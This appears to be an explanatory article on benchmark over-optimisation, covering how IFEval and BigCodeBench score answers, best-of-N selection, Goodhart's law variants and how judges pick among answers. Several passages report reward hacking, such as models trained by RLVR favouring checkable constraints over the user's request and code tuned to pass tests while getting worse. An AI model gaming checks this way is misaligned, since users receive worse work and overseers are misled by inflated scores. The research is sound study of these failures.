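# Over-optimisation of instruction-following and coding tests: why gains on IFEval and BigCodeBench can fail to transfer

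## What IFEval and BigCodeBench measure, and what it means for a gain to transfer

In the evaluation of language models, over-optimisation means pushing a measurable score so far that it keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The score being pushed is called the proxy, and the quality it stands for is called true quality. Researchers cannot measure true quality directly, so they substitute a more trusted measure that they keep out of the optimisation. For example, a developer who wants answers that do what users ask might train a model using, as the proxy, a count of how many word limits its answers respect.

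IFEval and BigCodeBench are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. IFEval, short for Instruction-Following Eval, checks whether a model's answer obeys simple constraints such as a word limit. BigCodeBench checks whether a program written by a model passes a set of tests. Both are scored by a verifier, an ordinary program that checks answers by rule, without a human rater or a second language model. As a result, the scores are repeatable and take little effort to produce, but they are also easy to optimise.

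### How IFEval scores an answer

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses only instructions that a short program can check, to avoid relying on human raters, who are slow and expensive, or language models, which may rate responses wrongly. For example, it includes requests for more than 400 words but excludes requests for a funny tone, because there is no clear standard for judging one.

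IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 types of constraint. Several types limit length, counted in words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid particular words, or set format rules such as valid JSON, an exact number of bullet points, no commas, or all lower case. The researchers wrote the prompts by appending one to three randomly chosen constraints to a plain request. They used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited every prompt by hand.

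One of their published examples asks who built the first artificial ice rink, requests the name, location and year, and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. The sample answer gives John Gamgee; London, England; 1876. Only the word limit has a check behind it. The program counts 11 words, compares 11 with 487 and records the constraint as followed. It would record the same for an answer that credited Napoleon, for one that left out the year, and for the single word "No". The request for three labelled items reads like a constraint too, but no code tests it. (A 487-word ceiling on a question with an 11-word answer also does very little work.)

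Each of IFEval's four scores uses either strict or loose accuracy. Strict accuracy applies the check to the answer as written. Loose accuracy applies it to eight versions of the answer and gives credit if any version passes. These are the original and every combination of three edits: removing the markdown asterisks, the first line, or the last line. Zhou's team added the loose version because a required closing phrase fails a plain text match if it is in bold or followed by "Hope it helps." Loose accuracy also produces some false positives, where the verifier accepts a wrong answer. For example, an answer slightly over its word limit can pass once the program removes the first line.

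Strict and loose accuracy are each measured at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the answers meet. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts where the answer meets every constraint. For example, one prompt asks whether Prada or Nike makes the better sneakers, and requires a reply in capitals that includes a postscript and uses the word "sneaker" at least ten times. A reply in capitals that has a postscript but uses the word only nine times scores two out of three at instruction level and zero at prompt level.

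Two reports' IFEval scores may differ by several points only because the reports calculate them differently. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues scored one set of GPT-4 answers at 76.89% for prompt-level strict accuracy and 85.37% for instruction-level loose accuracy. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives the average of all four scores.

### How BigCodeBench scores a program

BigCodeBench, by Terry Yue Zhuo and colleagues, consists of 1,140 tasks, each requiring one Python function. It emphasises practical programming with existing software libraries. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) reports 723 different function calls from 139 libraries, in seven domains ranging from computation to cryptography. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reports an average of 2.8 libraries per task.

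Every task comes with a reference solution and a suite of unit tests, small programs that call the function and check what it returns. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025) reports an average of 5.6 tests per task, with about 99% branch coverage. Branch coverage is the share of a program's branches (the paths it takes when an "if" condition is true or false) that the tests run at least once. Coverage of 99% means that the tests execute nearly all of the code, but it doesn't measure how closely they check the results.

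Each task has two wordings. The "complete" prompt is a structured description with parameters and examples, while the "instruct" prompt is a shorter request closer to what a person would type. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that models in the original evaluation scored 8.5% lower on average with the instruct prompt. A Hard subset contains 148 tasks with 854 tests in total. These tasks need more than two libraries and have longer than average solutions, and models failed more than half of their attempts at them when the benchmark's makers chose the subset.

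The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which the model's one attempt passes every test. Pass@5 gives credit if at least one of five attempts does. The official BigCodeBench leaderboard ranks models by pass@1 with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The leaderboard also "calibrates" the score, which in the evaluation toolkit EvalScope means putting the task's given opening lines before the model's program so that the function's name and inputs match what the tests expect.

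In BigCodeBench's task 0, for example, the model must write a function that takes a list of numbers, goes through every ordering of the list, shuffles each one, adds up the absolute differences between neighbours, and returns the average of those sums. The list 1, 2, 3 has six orderings. The order 1, 2, 3 gives 1 + 1 = 2, and 1, 3, 2 gives 2 + 1 = 3. All six give either 2 or 3, so a correct program returns a value from 2 to 3 that depends on the shuffles.

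That randomness makes the function awkward to test. The last test in the file, which EvalScope prints in its documentation, calls the function on 1, 2, 3 and then on 1, 2, 4, and requires only that the two results differ. A correct program passes, but so does one that just adds up the list, since it returns 6 and then 7. The incorrect program must be ruled out by the other tests. EvalScope also shows a stricter check, in a Hard task about downloading files from a server, where a test requires one precise error message.

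*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* points out that passing every test does not guarantee readable or maintainable code. Test suites also have flaws, such as the tasks documented in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) whose description and tests contradict each other.

### Choosing answers and training on them

A developer can raise a score by choosing better among the answers a model already produces, or by training the model to produce different ones. The model that writes the candidate answers is called the generator. In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates them, and the highest-scoring answer becomes the output. The scorer may be a verifier, a judge, or a reward model. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to rate or compare answers. A reward model is trained to give an answer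 a single number that predicts human preference or correctness.

Suppose a generator writes ten programs for one task and three of them are correct. A random pick succeeds 30% of the time. An oracle, which picks a correct answer whenever the pool contains one, succeeds every time. A real judge's success rate usually falls between these two, but it can be worse than chance if the judge selects for the wrong features. The greedy answer is another useful comparison because it requires only one attempt.

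Training works on the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to each training prompt, a verifier scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, write the reward for instruction-following as

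r(c, y) = (1/n) × [v₁(c₁, y) + … + vₙ(cₙ, y)]

where y is the answer, c₁ to cₙ are the constraints in the prompt, and each v is 1 if the answer satisfies its constraint and 0 if not. An answer that meets two constraints out of three earns 2/3. The user's actual request appears nowhere in the formula. For the ice-rink prompt, c₁ is the word limit, and the question about the ice rink plays no part in the reward.

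### Over-optimisation, overfitting and leaked test data

Ordinary overfitting means that a model fits its particular training examples and does worse on new examples of the same sort. Contamination means that test items leaked into the training data, so the model's score partly reflects memory. Testing the model on new items marked the same way reveals both problems, because the inflated score drops.

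An over-optimised model can still pass that check. A model that had learned to give a three-word answer to every request with a word limit would do just as well on 541 new prompts with word limits, because the weakness is in the marking, which has not changed. Only a different measure would reveal the problem. Over-optimisation can also occur without training. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, but the judge can still select answers that it overrates.

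Researchers don't always distinguish overfitting from over-optimisation, and actual gains can involve both. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, write that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints, meaning the 25 types of constraint and not only the individual prompts. They use "over-optimization" only for the tendency they saw in models after RLVR to prioritise the constraint over the task.

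### The benchmark as proxy and the benchmark as truth

When a developer trains a model with IFEval's checks as the reward, or uses BigCodeBench's tests to pick the best of several programs, the benchmark is the proxy for true quality. Either procedure will raise the benchmark score if it works at all, so a higher score is little evidence of better true quality unless a held-out test also shows a gain. A held-out test is one that was not used to train the model or choose the answers being scored.

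Other experiments treat the benchmark score as the ground truth. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that tests how well judges pick answers. In its selection task, a generator writes ten answers to each prompt, one by greedy decoding and nine by random sampling, and a judge chooses among them without seeing their official scores. IFEval's prompt-level strict accuracy or BigCodeBench's pass@1 then measures how well the judge chose. Here the judge's rating is the proxy, and a rise in the benchmark score counts as evidence in the judge's favour. *Conv-to-Bench* (2026) also uses BigCodeBench as the reference standard, in this case to check a new set of coding tasks drawn from conversations between users and assistants.

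Yoon and colleagues reverse this arrangement, treating the verifier's score as the proxy and using three strong language models to judge whether the answer is good. Both designs are reasonable, since neither instrument measures all of true quality, but they can treat the same answer differently. If a judge prefers a full and accurate answer that runs ten words over the limit, an experiment that treats IFEval as the truth would count that preference as a mistake, while Yoon's design would record a high-quality answer that failed its constraint.

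### Three kinds of transfer

A gain transfers when it also appears on a measure that had no part in producing it. The kind of transfer closest to the original test is to new items, which can be fresh prompts, constraint types the model did not train on, or tests that nobody used to select the program. Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to measure this kind of transfer. It has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types that IFEval lacks, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. The underlying requests come from real user conversations held back from public release.

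A gain may or may not also transfer to qualities of the answer that the test doesn't check. Yoon and colleagues use IFBench's verifiers to measure constraint satisfaction, which is how often an answer obeys the checkable constraints. They separately use judges' ratings from 1 to 10 to measure response quality, which is how well the answer deals with the underlying request. For code, the unchecked qualities include how well the program is organised. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found cases where a model that could see the tests wrote passing code that was harder to reuse.

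Doing well on new test items does not guarantee better answers. A model could learn a general habit of sacrificing the quality of its answer to satisfy a constraint. That habit would also work on constraint types the model had not seen in training, so its IFBench score would rise while its answers got worse.

The last kind, and the hardest to measure, is transfer to use, meaning that the gain helps somebody doing actual work. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from the AI coding company Cognition, describes one attempt to measure it. The benchmark has 150 tasks prepared with maintainers of open-source software, and a solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would require before accepting the code. This is much closer to actual work than passing five or six unit tests, but the list of criteria is still fixed, so a developer could optimise against it too.

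### Current scores

By 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues called IFEval saturated, meaning it left little room for higher scores. Many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough guide to its size). On IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' own test, leading models of the time such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

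IFBench has since become the usual main measure of instruction-following, and scores on it have risen. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a developer's report from November, gives 73.71 for the developer's own model, 73.55 for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, 73.00 for the earlier DeepSeek-V4 Flash and 59.87 for GLM-5.3 Flash. Yoon and colleagues note that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and several reports on frontier models use only IFBench's constraint scores to assess instruction-following. IFEval now appears mainly in research papers such as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), which reports scores on both benchmarks.

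*Seed-Coder* (2025) reports that a model with eight billion parameters scored 53.3% on the full BigCodeBench set and 26.4% on the Hard subset, using the complete prompts. With the instruct prompts, Ben Sghaier and colleagues measured 24.4% on the Hard subset for GPT5-nano. Both are small models from 2025, so their scores don't show what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026.

Developers now seem to report BigCodeBench scores only rarely. LLM Stats' *BigCodeBench* tracking page lists two models. At the end of August 2026, the top entry on another tracker, AnotherWrapper (2026), was Gemini Diffusion at 45.4%. That is lower than the Seed-Coder figure from a year earlier, so first place on that tracker reflects who submitted scores more than which model writes the best code. Researchers still use BigCodeBench regularly, though, often as ground truth.

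## Why picking the highest-scoring answer overstates its quality

Every score contains some error, so an answer can rank first because it is good, because the scorer overrated it, or both. Picking the highest-scoring answer therefore tends to favour overrated ones, and the top score is too high on average, even if the scorer's errors average out to zero across all the answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

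The error that matters is in the score used to pick the answer. That is the benchmark's own score when IFEval or BigCodeBench is the proxy, and the judge's rating when the benchmark serves as the truth. A developer who saves many versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score is likely to overestimate its quality for the same reason. The experiments that trace this effect furthest used reward models and small simulated worlds, where researchers can optimise a proxy as far as they like, rather than either benchmark.

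### When the error is random

Suppose an answer's score S is its quality Q plus an error E, where Q and E are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. Let m_N be the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. The winner's expected score is then

E[S of the winner] = m_N × sd(S)

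where sd(S) is the standard deviation of the scores. For normal variables, the expected quality of an answer with score s is a fixed share of that score:

E[Q | S = s] = s × var(Q) / var(S)

Here var(S) = var(Q) + var(E), because the two are independent. Putting the two formulas together gives the winner's expected quality:

E[Q of the winner] = m_N × sd(S) × var(Q) / var(S)

If quality and error both have a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-16 then raises the expected score by 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Half of that, 1.25, is better quality, and the other half is error that happened to raise the selected answer's score. With 1,000 samples, the score rises by 4.58 and quality by 2.29.

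A noisier scorer increases the reported gain but reduces the real one. If the error variance is 3 instead of 1, best-of-16 raises the score by 3.53 but quality by only 0.88. A developer who chose between two scorers by comparing their reported gains would therefore pick the worse one.

In this model, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the formula for the share and show that it is also approximately right when the error isn't normal but stays within narrow limits. They point out that if this were the only problem, true quality would always rise with the score. A developer who knew the two variances could correct the reported gain by multiplying the score by var(Q)/var(S). This wouldn't change which answer ranks highest, since it shrinks every score by the same proportion.

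### When the error is concentrated at the top

Quality can fall only if the highest scores go to bad answers. Suppose a judge picks among programs for a BigCodeBench task, and the benchmark's tests determine which programs are correct. Two per cent of the generator's programs are incorrect, but the judge scores them above all the others. Half of the remaining programs are correct, and the judge ranks them all above the other half.

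The judge picks a correct program only if the pool contains no program that fools it and at least one that is correct. The chance of that is

0.98^N × (1 − 0.5^N)

Suppose also that the judge gives 0 to a wrong program when it detects the error, 1 to a correct program, and 2 to a wrong program when it misses the error.

| Samples (N) | Chance that the chosen program is correct | Judge's average rating of its choice |
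|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 36 | 0.48 | 1.52 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 1.73 |

The judge's pick is most likely to be correct with five samples. Up to that point, another sample helps mainly because the pool might otherwise contain no correct program. That benefit roughly halves with every sample, while the risk of adding a program that fools the judge stays at 2%. The fifth sample raises the chance that the pool contains a correct program by 3.3 percentage points, which outweighs the risk, but the sixth raises it by only 1.6. From 36 samples on, the judge does worse than a random pick, even though the ratings of its picks rise throughout.

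This judge would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. Given a random pair of programs, one correct and one incorrect, it scores the correct one higher 96% of the time. The 4% error rate hardly matters when the judge compares two programs, but when it compares 64, its errors determine which program it picks.

Independent error can also undo the gain if extreme errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies a measure that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. It finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if the discrepancy follows a power law, where huge values are rare but not negligible, and its tail is thicker than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

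### Measuring how far selection has moved the output

Best-of-16 and a month of training can both raise a proxy, but N doesn't apply to training and training steps don't apply to best-of-N. Researchers therefore often measure how far the optimised output has moved from the generator's ordinary output, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers y of p(y) × log[p(y) / q(y)]

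Here q(y) is the probability that the generator originally writes answer y, and p(y) is the probability of that answer after selection or training. The logarithm is large for an answer that has become much more likely, and the sum averages the logarithm over all answers, weighted by p(y). The divergence is zero if p and q are identical. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-N the divergence follows from N alone. Rank everything the generator might write by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Ordinary answers spread evenly over this range. The best of N lies below u only if all N answers do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's position has density N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the winner, log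 u averages −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Because of the logarithm, each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples.

The derivation assumes that no two answers are the same or tie on score. In practice they often do, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. For example, if a generator writes the same answer every time, best-of-16 gives the same output as a single attempt, so the true divergence is zero, but the formula still gives 1.8.

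### How true quality rises and falls in practice

Paying people to rate thousands of answers to each prompt would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They then optimised a generator's answers against these proxies, using best-of-N in some runs and reinforcement learning in others, and measured how the gold score changed.

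The gold score rose at first and later fell under both methods. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the unoptimised generator. The coefficients α and β are fitted and vary with the method and the proxy. A larger α means faster improvement at the start, and a larger β means the improvement stops sooner.

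The best-of-N curve has a slope of α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but by the paper's formula that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-N reaches at about 147 samples. The gain falls back to zero at d = 4, which is 16 nats or about 24 million samples, so with these coefficients the score declines very slowly as samples are added.

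The reinforcement-learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that its formula can't be right very close to the starting point, where the slope would be infinite. The best-of-N curve has better support. They chose its form from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then gave good predictions for a new test with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller β and led to higher gold scores, and training on more comparisons also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The generator's size mattered less than one might expect. A generator with six billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

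Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both before its gold score peaked and as the score then fell. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise. Penalising KL divergence during training is a common safeguard, but in their set-up it worked no better than stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

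The curves are averages, and results on individual prompts are much less regular. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer among ten samples was "A sponge". Among 100 samples it was a sentence about a tornado, and among 30,000 it was one about potholes. The gold model scored the pothole answer 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so it makes mistakes too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the gold labels and what people want. Over-optimisation could therefore be worse than the curves suggest when judged by real users.

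### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Researchers often describe these failures with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting for a proxy also selects for the noise in it. Independent, normally distributed error produces this effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest person available is probably not the best player.

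The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built to measure. For language models, Gao and colleagues suggest the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in a reward model's training data, the model may learn to reward length without limit, and heavy optimisation will then produce answers far longer than any it trained on. Gao and colleagues think this variant causes most of the fall in their gold scores, and so most of β, while the regressional variant shows up as a lower α than the proxy's own scores would lead one to expect. *Embedded Agency* notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because they don't appear in typical outputs.

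The causal variant requires someone to intervene on the measure or on something connected to it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who changes students' grades, which does nothing for their learning. Models that keep to IFEval's word limits may tend to be careful in other ways, but a script that cuts every answer off at the limit would raise the score without making the model more careful. Gao and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include a judge selecting long answers because length and quality tend to go together, even though nobody has intervened. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that regressional or extremal.

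In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, another agent with its own goals responds to the measure. The standard example is the story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras. Gao and colleagues didn't expect this in their experiment because they thought their GPT-3-family models weren't capable enough. They warned that their curves might not hold for models that are capable enough.

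The regressional and extremal variants are the main concern when a developer only selects, while training can bring in all four.

### A geometric account of the fall during training

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training on a proxy can help at first and then do harm, even if the proxy has no noise and never changes. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every possible behaviour is a point in a space. These points fill a region with flat walls, because the frequencies can't be negative and must add up to a fixed total. A reward is a direction in this space, and training moves the agent towards higher reward.

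Suppose, to simplify, that an answer has a fixed word limit and must both meet the prompt's constraints and address the user's request. Let x be the share of words used for the constraints and y the share used for the request, so x + y can't exceed 1. The proxy is 2x + y and true quality is x + 2y. The vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2) are about 37 degrees apart, so the two measures mostly agree.

Training starts with x and y at zero and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, adding two units of x for each unit of y. True quality also rises, reaching 1.33 when the budget runs out at x = 2/3 and y = 1/3. From there, the only way to raise the proxy is to reduce y and increase x. This raises the proxy from 1.67 to 2 but lowers true quality from 1.33 to 1. The budget limit causes this drop, since the proxy and the goal stay the same throughout.

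Hitting a wall doesn't always reduce true quality. If true quality were 3x + 2y, trading y for x would still improve it. In a realistic problem the path hits many walls, and each change of direction brings a new risk that true quality will fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that this risk is smaller when the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions, and that it grows as optimisation continues.

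In simulated grids, trees and random environments with randomly generated pairs of true and proxy rewards, true reward fell at some point as the proxy was optimised in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how the rewards were generated, so it isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows that a fall is common but not inevitable.

They also derived a rule for stopping early. The developer assumes a maximum angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops when the proxy is improving so slowly that some true reward within that angle could be falling. The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The word-budget example shows why the rule loses reward. A developer who knows only that the angle is at most 37 degrees has to stop when the budget runs out. If true quality is 3x +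 2y, training ends at 2.67 when 3 was available.

### A fall from selection alone

Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, tested whether picking the highest-scoring answer can cause over-optimisation even when the model doesn't revise its answers in response to their scores. The task was to write a program that finds recurring patterns in DNA. The proxy was a small test on 15 DNA-binding proteins, and a held-out benchmark with 53 proteins measured true quality.

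Smith had one language model write two pools of programs, 114 from one prompt and 88 from another, starting afresh each time. Smith then simulated best-of-N 5,000 times for each N by drawing N programs from a pool, keeping the one with the highest proxy score and looking up its held-out score. As N grew, the chosen program's held-out score declined in the first pool but rose and levelled off in the second.

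In the first pool, the held-out score fell as N grew because the program with the highest proxy score did badly on the held-out benchmark, and a large best-of-N almost always selects that program. This shows that selection is enough to cause a fall, but one bad program out of 114 is little evidence of how often to expect one. For most programs, the two scores rose and fell together. But the program with the best held-out score, 0.876, had an unremarkable proxy score of 0.802, so a large best-of-N would not have selected it.

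Repeatedly revising an answer can also make it worse. In one run, an agent kept reworking its program to raise the proxy score, and the held-out score rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699.

### When selecting by a proxy is harmless

An inaccurate score can still rank answers perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. Best-of-N sampling with this proxy still picks the best answer, so drawing more samples can't lower the average quality of the chosen answer. The same is true of any proxy that always rises when quality rises.

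Khalaf and colleagues show that when the proxy makes ranking errors, drawing more samples eventually helps if true quality is still rising with the score at the very top of the ranking, and eventually hurts if it is falling there. They list four possible patterns as the number of samples, N, grows: quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

They also state a theorem that the curve can change direction only once, whatever the relation between score and quality, but this is too general. Suppose an answer is good only if it lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the judge's ranking, or between the 99th and 99.5th. A random answer is then good 20.5% of the time, the best of 10 about 5%, the best of 140 about 25%, and the best of 1,000 less than 1%, so the curve changes direction more than once. The theorem holds if quality, plotted against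 the judge's ranking, changes direction at most once. That seems a reasonable assumption for many judges, but a developer who relies on it should check more than two or three values of N.

A small N also offers some protection, because the pool is unlikely to contain one of the rare answers that fool the judge. If 0.2% of programs in the earlier example fooled the judge, instead of 2%, the chance of choosing a correct program would peak at 98% with eight samples and still be 88% with 64. A pass/fail verdict can help too. With the original 2% rate, if the judge could only accept or reject programs and the developer picked at random among those accepted, the chance would level off at 96% rather than fall.

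Khalaf and colleagues tested a gentler selection method called soft best-of-N. It picks one of the N answers at random, favouring those with higher scores, and a single setting controls how strongly the score counts. In one experiment, they made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with the best setting achieved about 10% more true reward than always picking the highest-scoring answer. Finding that setting requires true-quality scores for a sample of answers, so a developer still has to use the more trusted measure at least once.

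## Judges and reward models choosing among answers

In JETTS and similar experiments, a judge or reward model is the proxy, and a benchmark such as IFEval or BigCodeBench serves as the ground truth. The judge is useful only if its picks score higher than the answers the generator would have given without it.

### How JETTS scores a judge

In JETTS, Zhou and colleagues tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained specifically to rate answers. The judges chose among answers from eight generators. Six of the generators wrote programs, and four answered IFEval's prompts.

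In JETTS, judges choose among answers in two ways. In the pairwise protocol, the judge compares every answer with every other, which makes 45 pairs for a pool of ten. Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so each pair goes to the judge twice, with the order swapped. An answer earns a point if it wins both times, and each answer gets half a point if the verdicts differ. In the single-rating protocol, the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 5. This takes 10 calls to the judge instead of 90, but it produces many ties, because judges often give most of the pool a 4 or a 5. When answers tie, JETTS averages their benchmark scores.

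The measure of success is normalised helpfulness:

h = (judge − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

Each term is a benchmark score. An h of 1 means the judge chose as well as an oracle, and an h of 0 means its choices scored the same as the greedy answers.

For example, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B passes 42.37% of BigCodeBench tasks with its greedy programs. A random pick from its ten programs passes 37.89%, and an oracle would pass 61.58%. SFR-Judge 70B, one of the two best judges overall, gave each program a single rating by adding up points for listed criteria, and its picks passed 41.07%. That gives

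h = (41.07 − 42.37) / (61.58 − 42.37) = −1.30 / 19.21 = −0.07

or about 15 fewer tasks out of 1,140 than the greedy programs. With a simpler prompt that asked for a mark from 1 to 5 without the list of criteria, the same judge reached 42.53%, an h of +0.01.

This judge's picks beat a random choice by 3.2 points, which is 13% of the gap between random choice and the oracle. But random samples from this generator score 4.5 points below its greedy program, so the judge's picks were still about 1.3 points worse than the greedy program.

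### Choosing among programs

Pairwise judging did better on BigCodeBench, at least for weaker generators. Llama 3.1 8B passes 31.67% of tasks with its greedy programs, and Skywork-Critic 70B raised that to 37.19%, a helpfulness (h) of 0.22. For Llama 3.1 70B, which passes 45.44%, every judge and reward model chose programs that passed less often than the greedy ones. Across JETTS's three coding benchmarks, helpfulness was negative on average and didn't improve as the judge got larger relative to the generator, although it did in mathematics.

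Training a model to be a judge may make it worse at judging code. When an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B was prompted to act as a judge, the answers it picked were about as good overall as those from greedy decoding. Specialised judges of the same size beat it on instruction-following but often did worse on code. Zhou's team also tried prompting SFR-Judge 8B to put correct functionality first when judging code. Its results got slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

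A separate JETTS task offers a clue about what goes wrong. The judge wrote a critique of an answer and the generator revised the answer in response. No judge's critiques gave better results than both the greedy answer and ordinary selection. When the researchers read through more than 100 of these revisions, they found judges giving high marks to wrong answers because they were easy to follow, and marking down correct answers over minor points of style. A clear, well-organised program that mishandles one input looks good to such a judge and fails BigCodeBench's tests. (Some of those tests are themselves faulty, so a few of the judges' apparent mistakes were probably good picks.)

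### Why judges did better on AlpacaEval than on IFEval

JETTS includes a second instruction-following benchmark, AlpacaEval, which has 805 requests. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one of its own, and the score is the share of comparisons that the answer wins. On average, judges improved on greedy answers under every protocol on AlpacaEval and under none on IFEval. The results for SFR-Judge 70B with pairwise judging show how large the difference is:

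| Generator | IFEval, greedy | IFEval, judge's pick | AlpacaEval, greedy | AlpacaEval, judge's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 74.7 | 27.3 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.3 | 83.0 | 35.5 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.2 | 82.6 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.6 | 85.0 | 52.0 | 63.7 |

This judge did help a little on IFEval for three generators out of four. Its average helpfulness was 0.10 there and 0.46 on AlpacaEval.

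One explanation is that the judge and AlpacaEval's grader, both language models, have similar preferences. If both favour thorough, confident, neatly formatted answers, the judge will pick answers that the grader scores highly, whether or not users are better off. IFEval's word counter doesn't reward those qualities. A shared preference for long answers can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also raised AlpacaEval's length-adjusted score, from 25.3 to 37.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the two models could still share other preferences.

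Part of the contrast comes from the baseline, though. On IFEval, greedy answers beat random samples by about five points for Llama 3.1 8B and three for Llama 3.1 70B. On AlpacaEval they have almost no advantage, and for both Qwen generators they are worse than random samples. If h is recalculated with random choice as the baseline instead of greedy, SFR-Judge 70B averages 0.42 on AlpacaEval and between 0.25 and 0.34 on IFEval. (The IFEval figure is a range because JETTS's tables give two different random scores for it.) So the stronger greedy baseline on IFEval accounts for at least half of the difference between the benchmarks for this judge.

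Judges may also be bad at checking constraints. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared judges and reward models with human voters and with IFEval's program. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on a reward model's scores.) With one of the two judging prompts they tried, GPT-4o mini agreed with the voters 66% of the time but with IFEval's program only 56% of the time. A taste that only language models share can't explain the difference, because the voters were people. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the voters saw answers from two different models, which are usually easier to tell apart than two answers from the same model.

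Some of the AlpacaEval gains probably arise because the judge and AlpacaEval's own evaluator favour similar answers, but JETTS can't show how much of the gain this explains. Having people compare the judge's picks with the greedy answers would test this directly.

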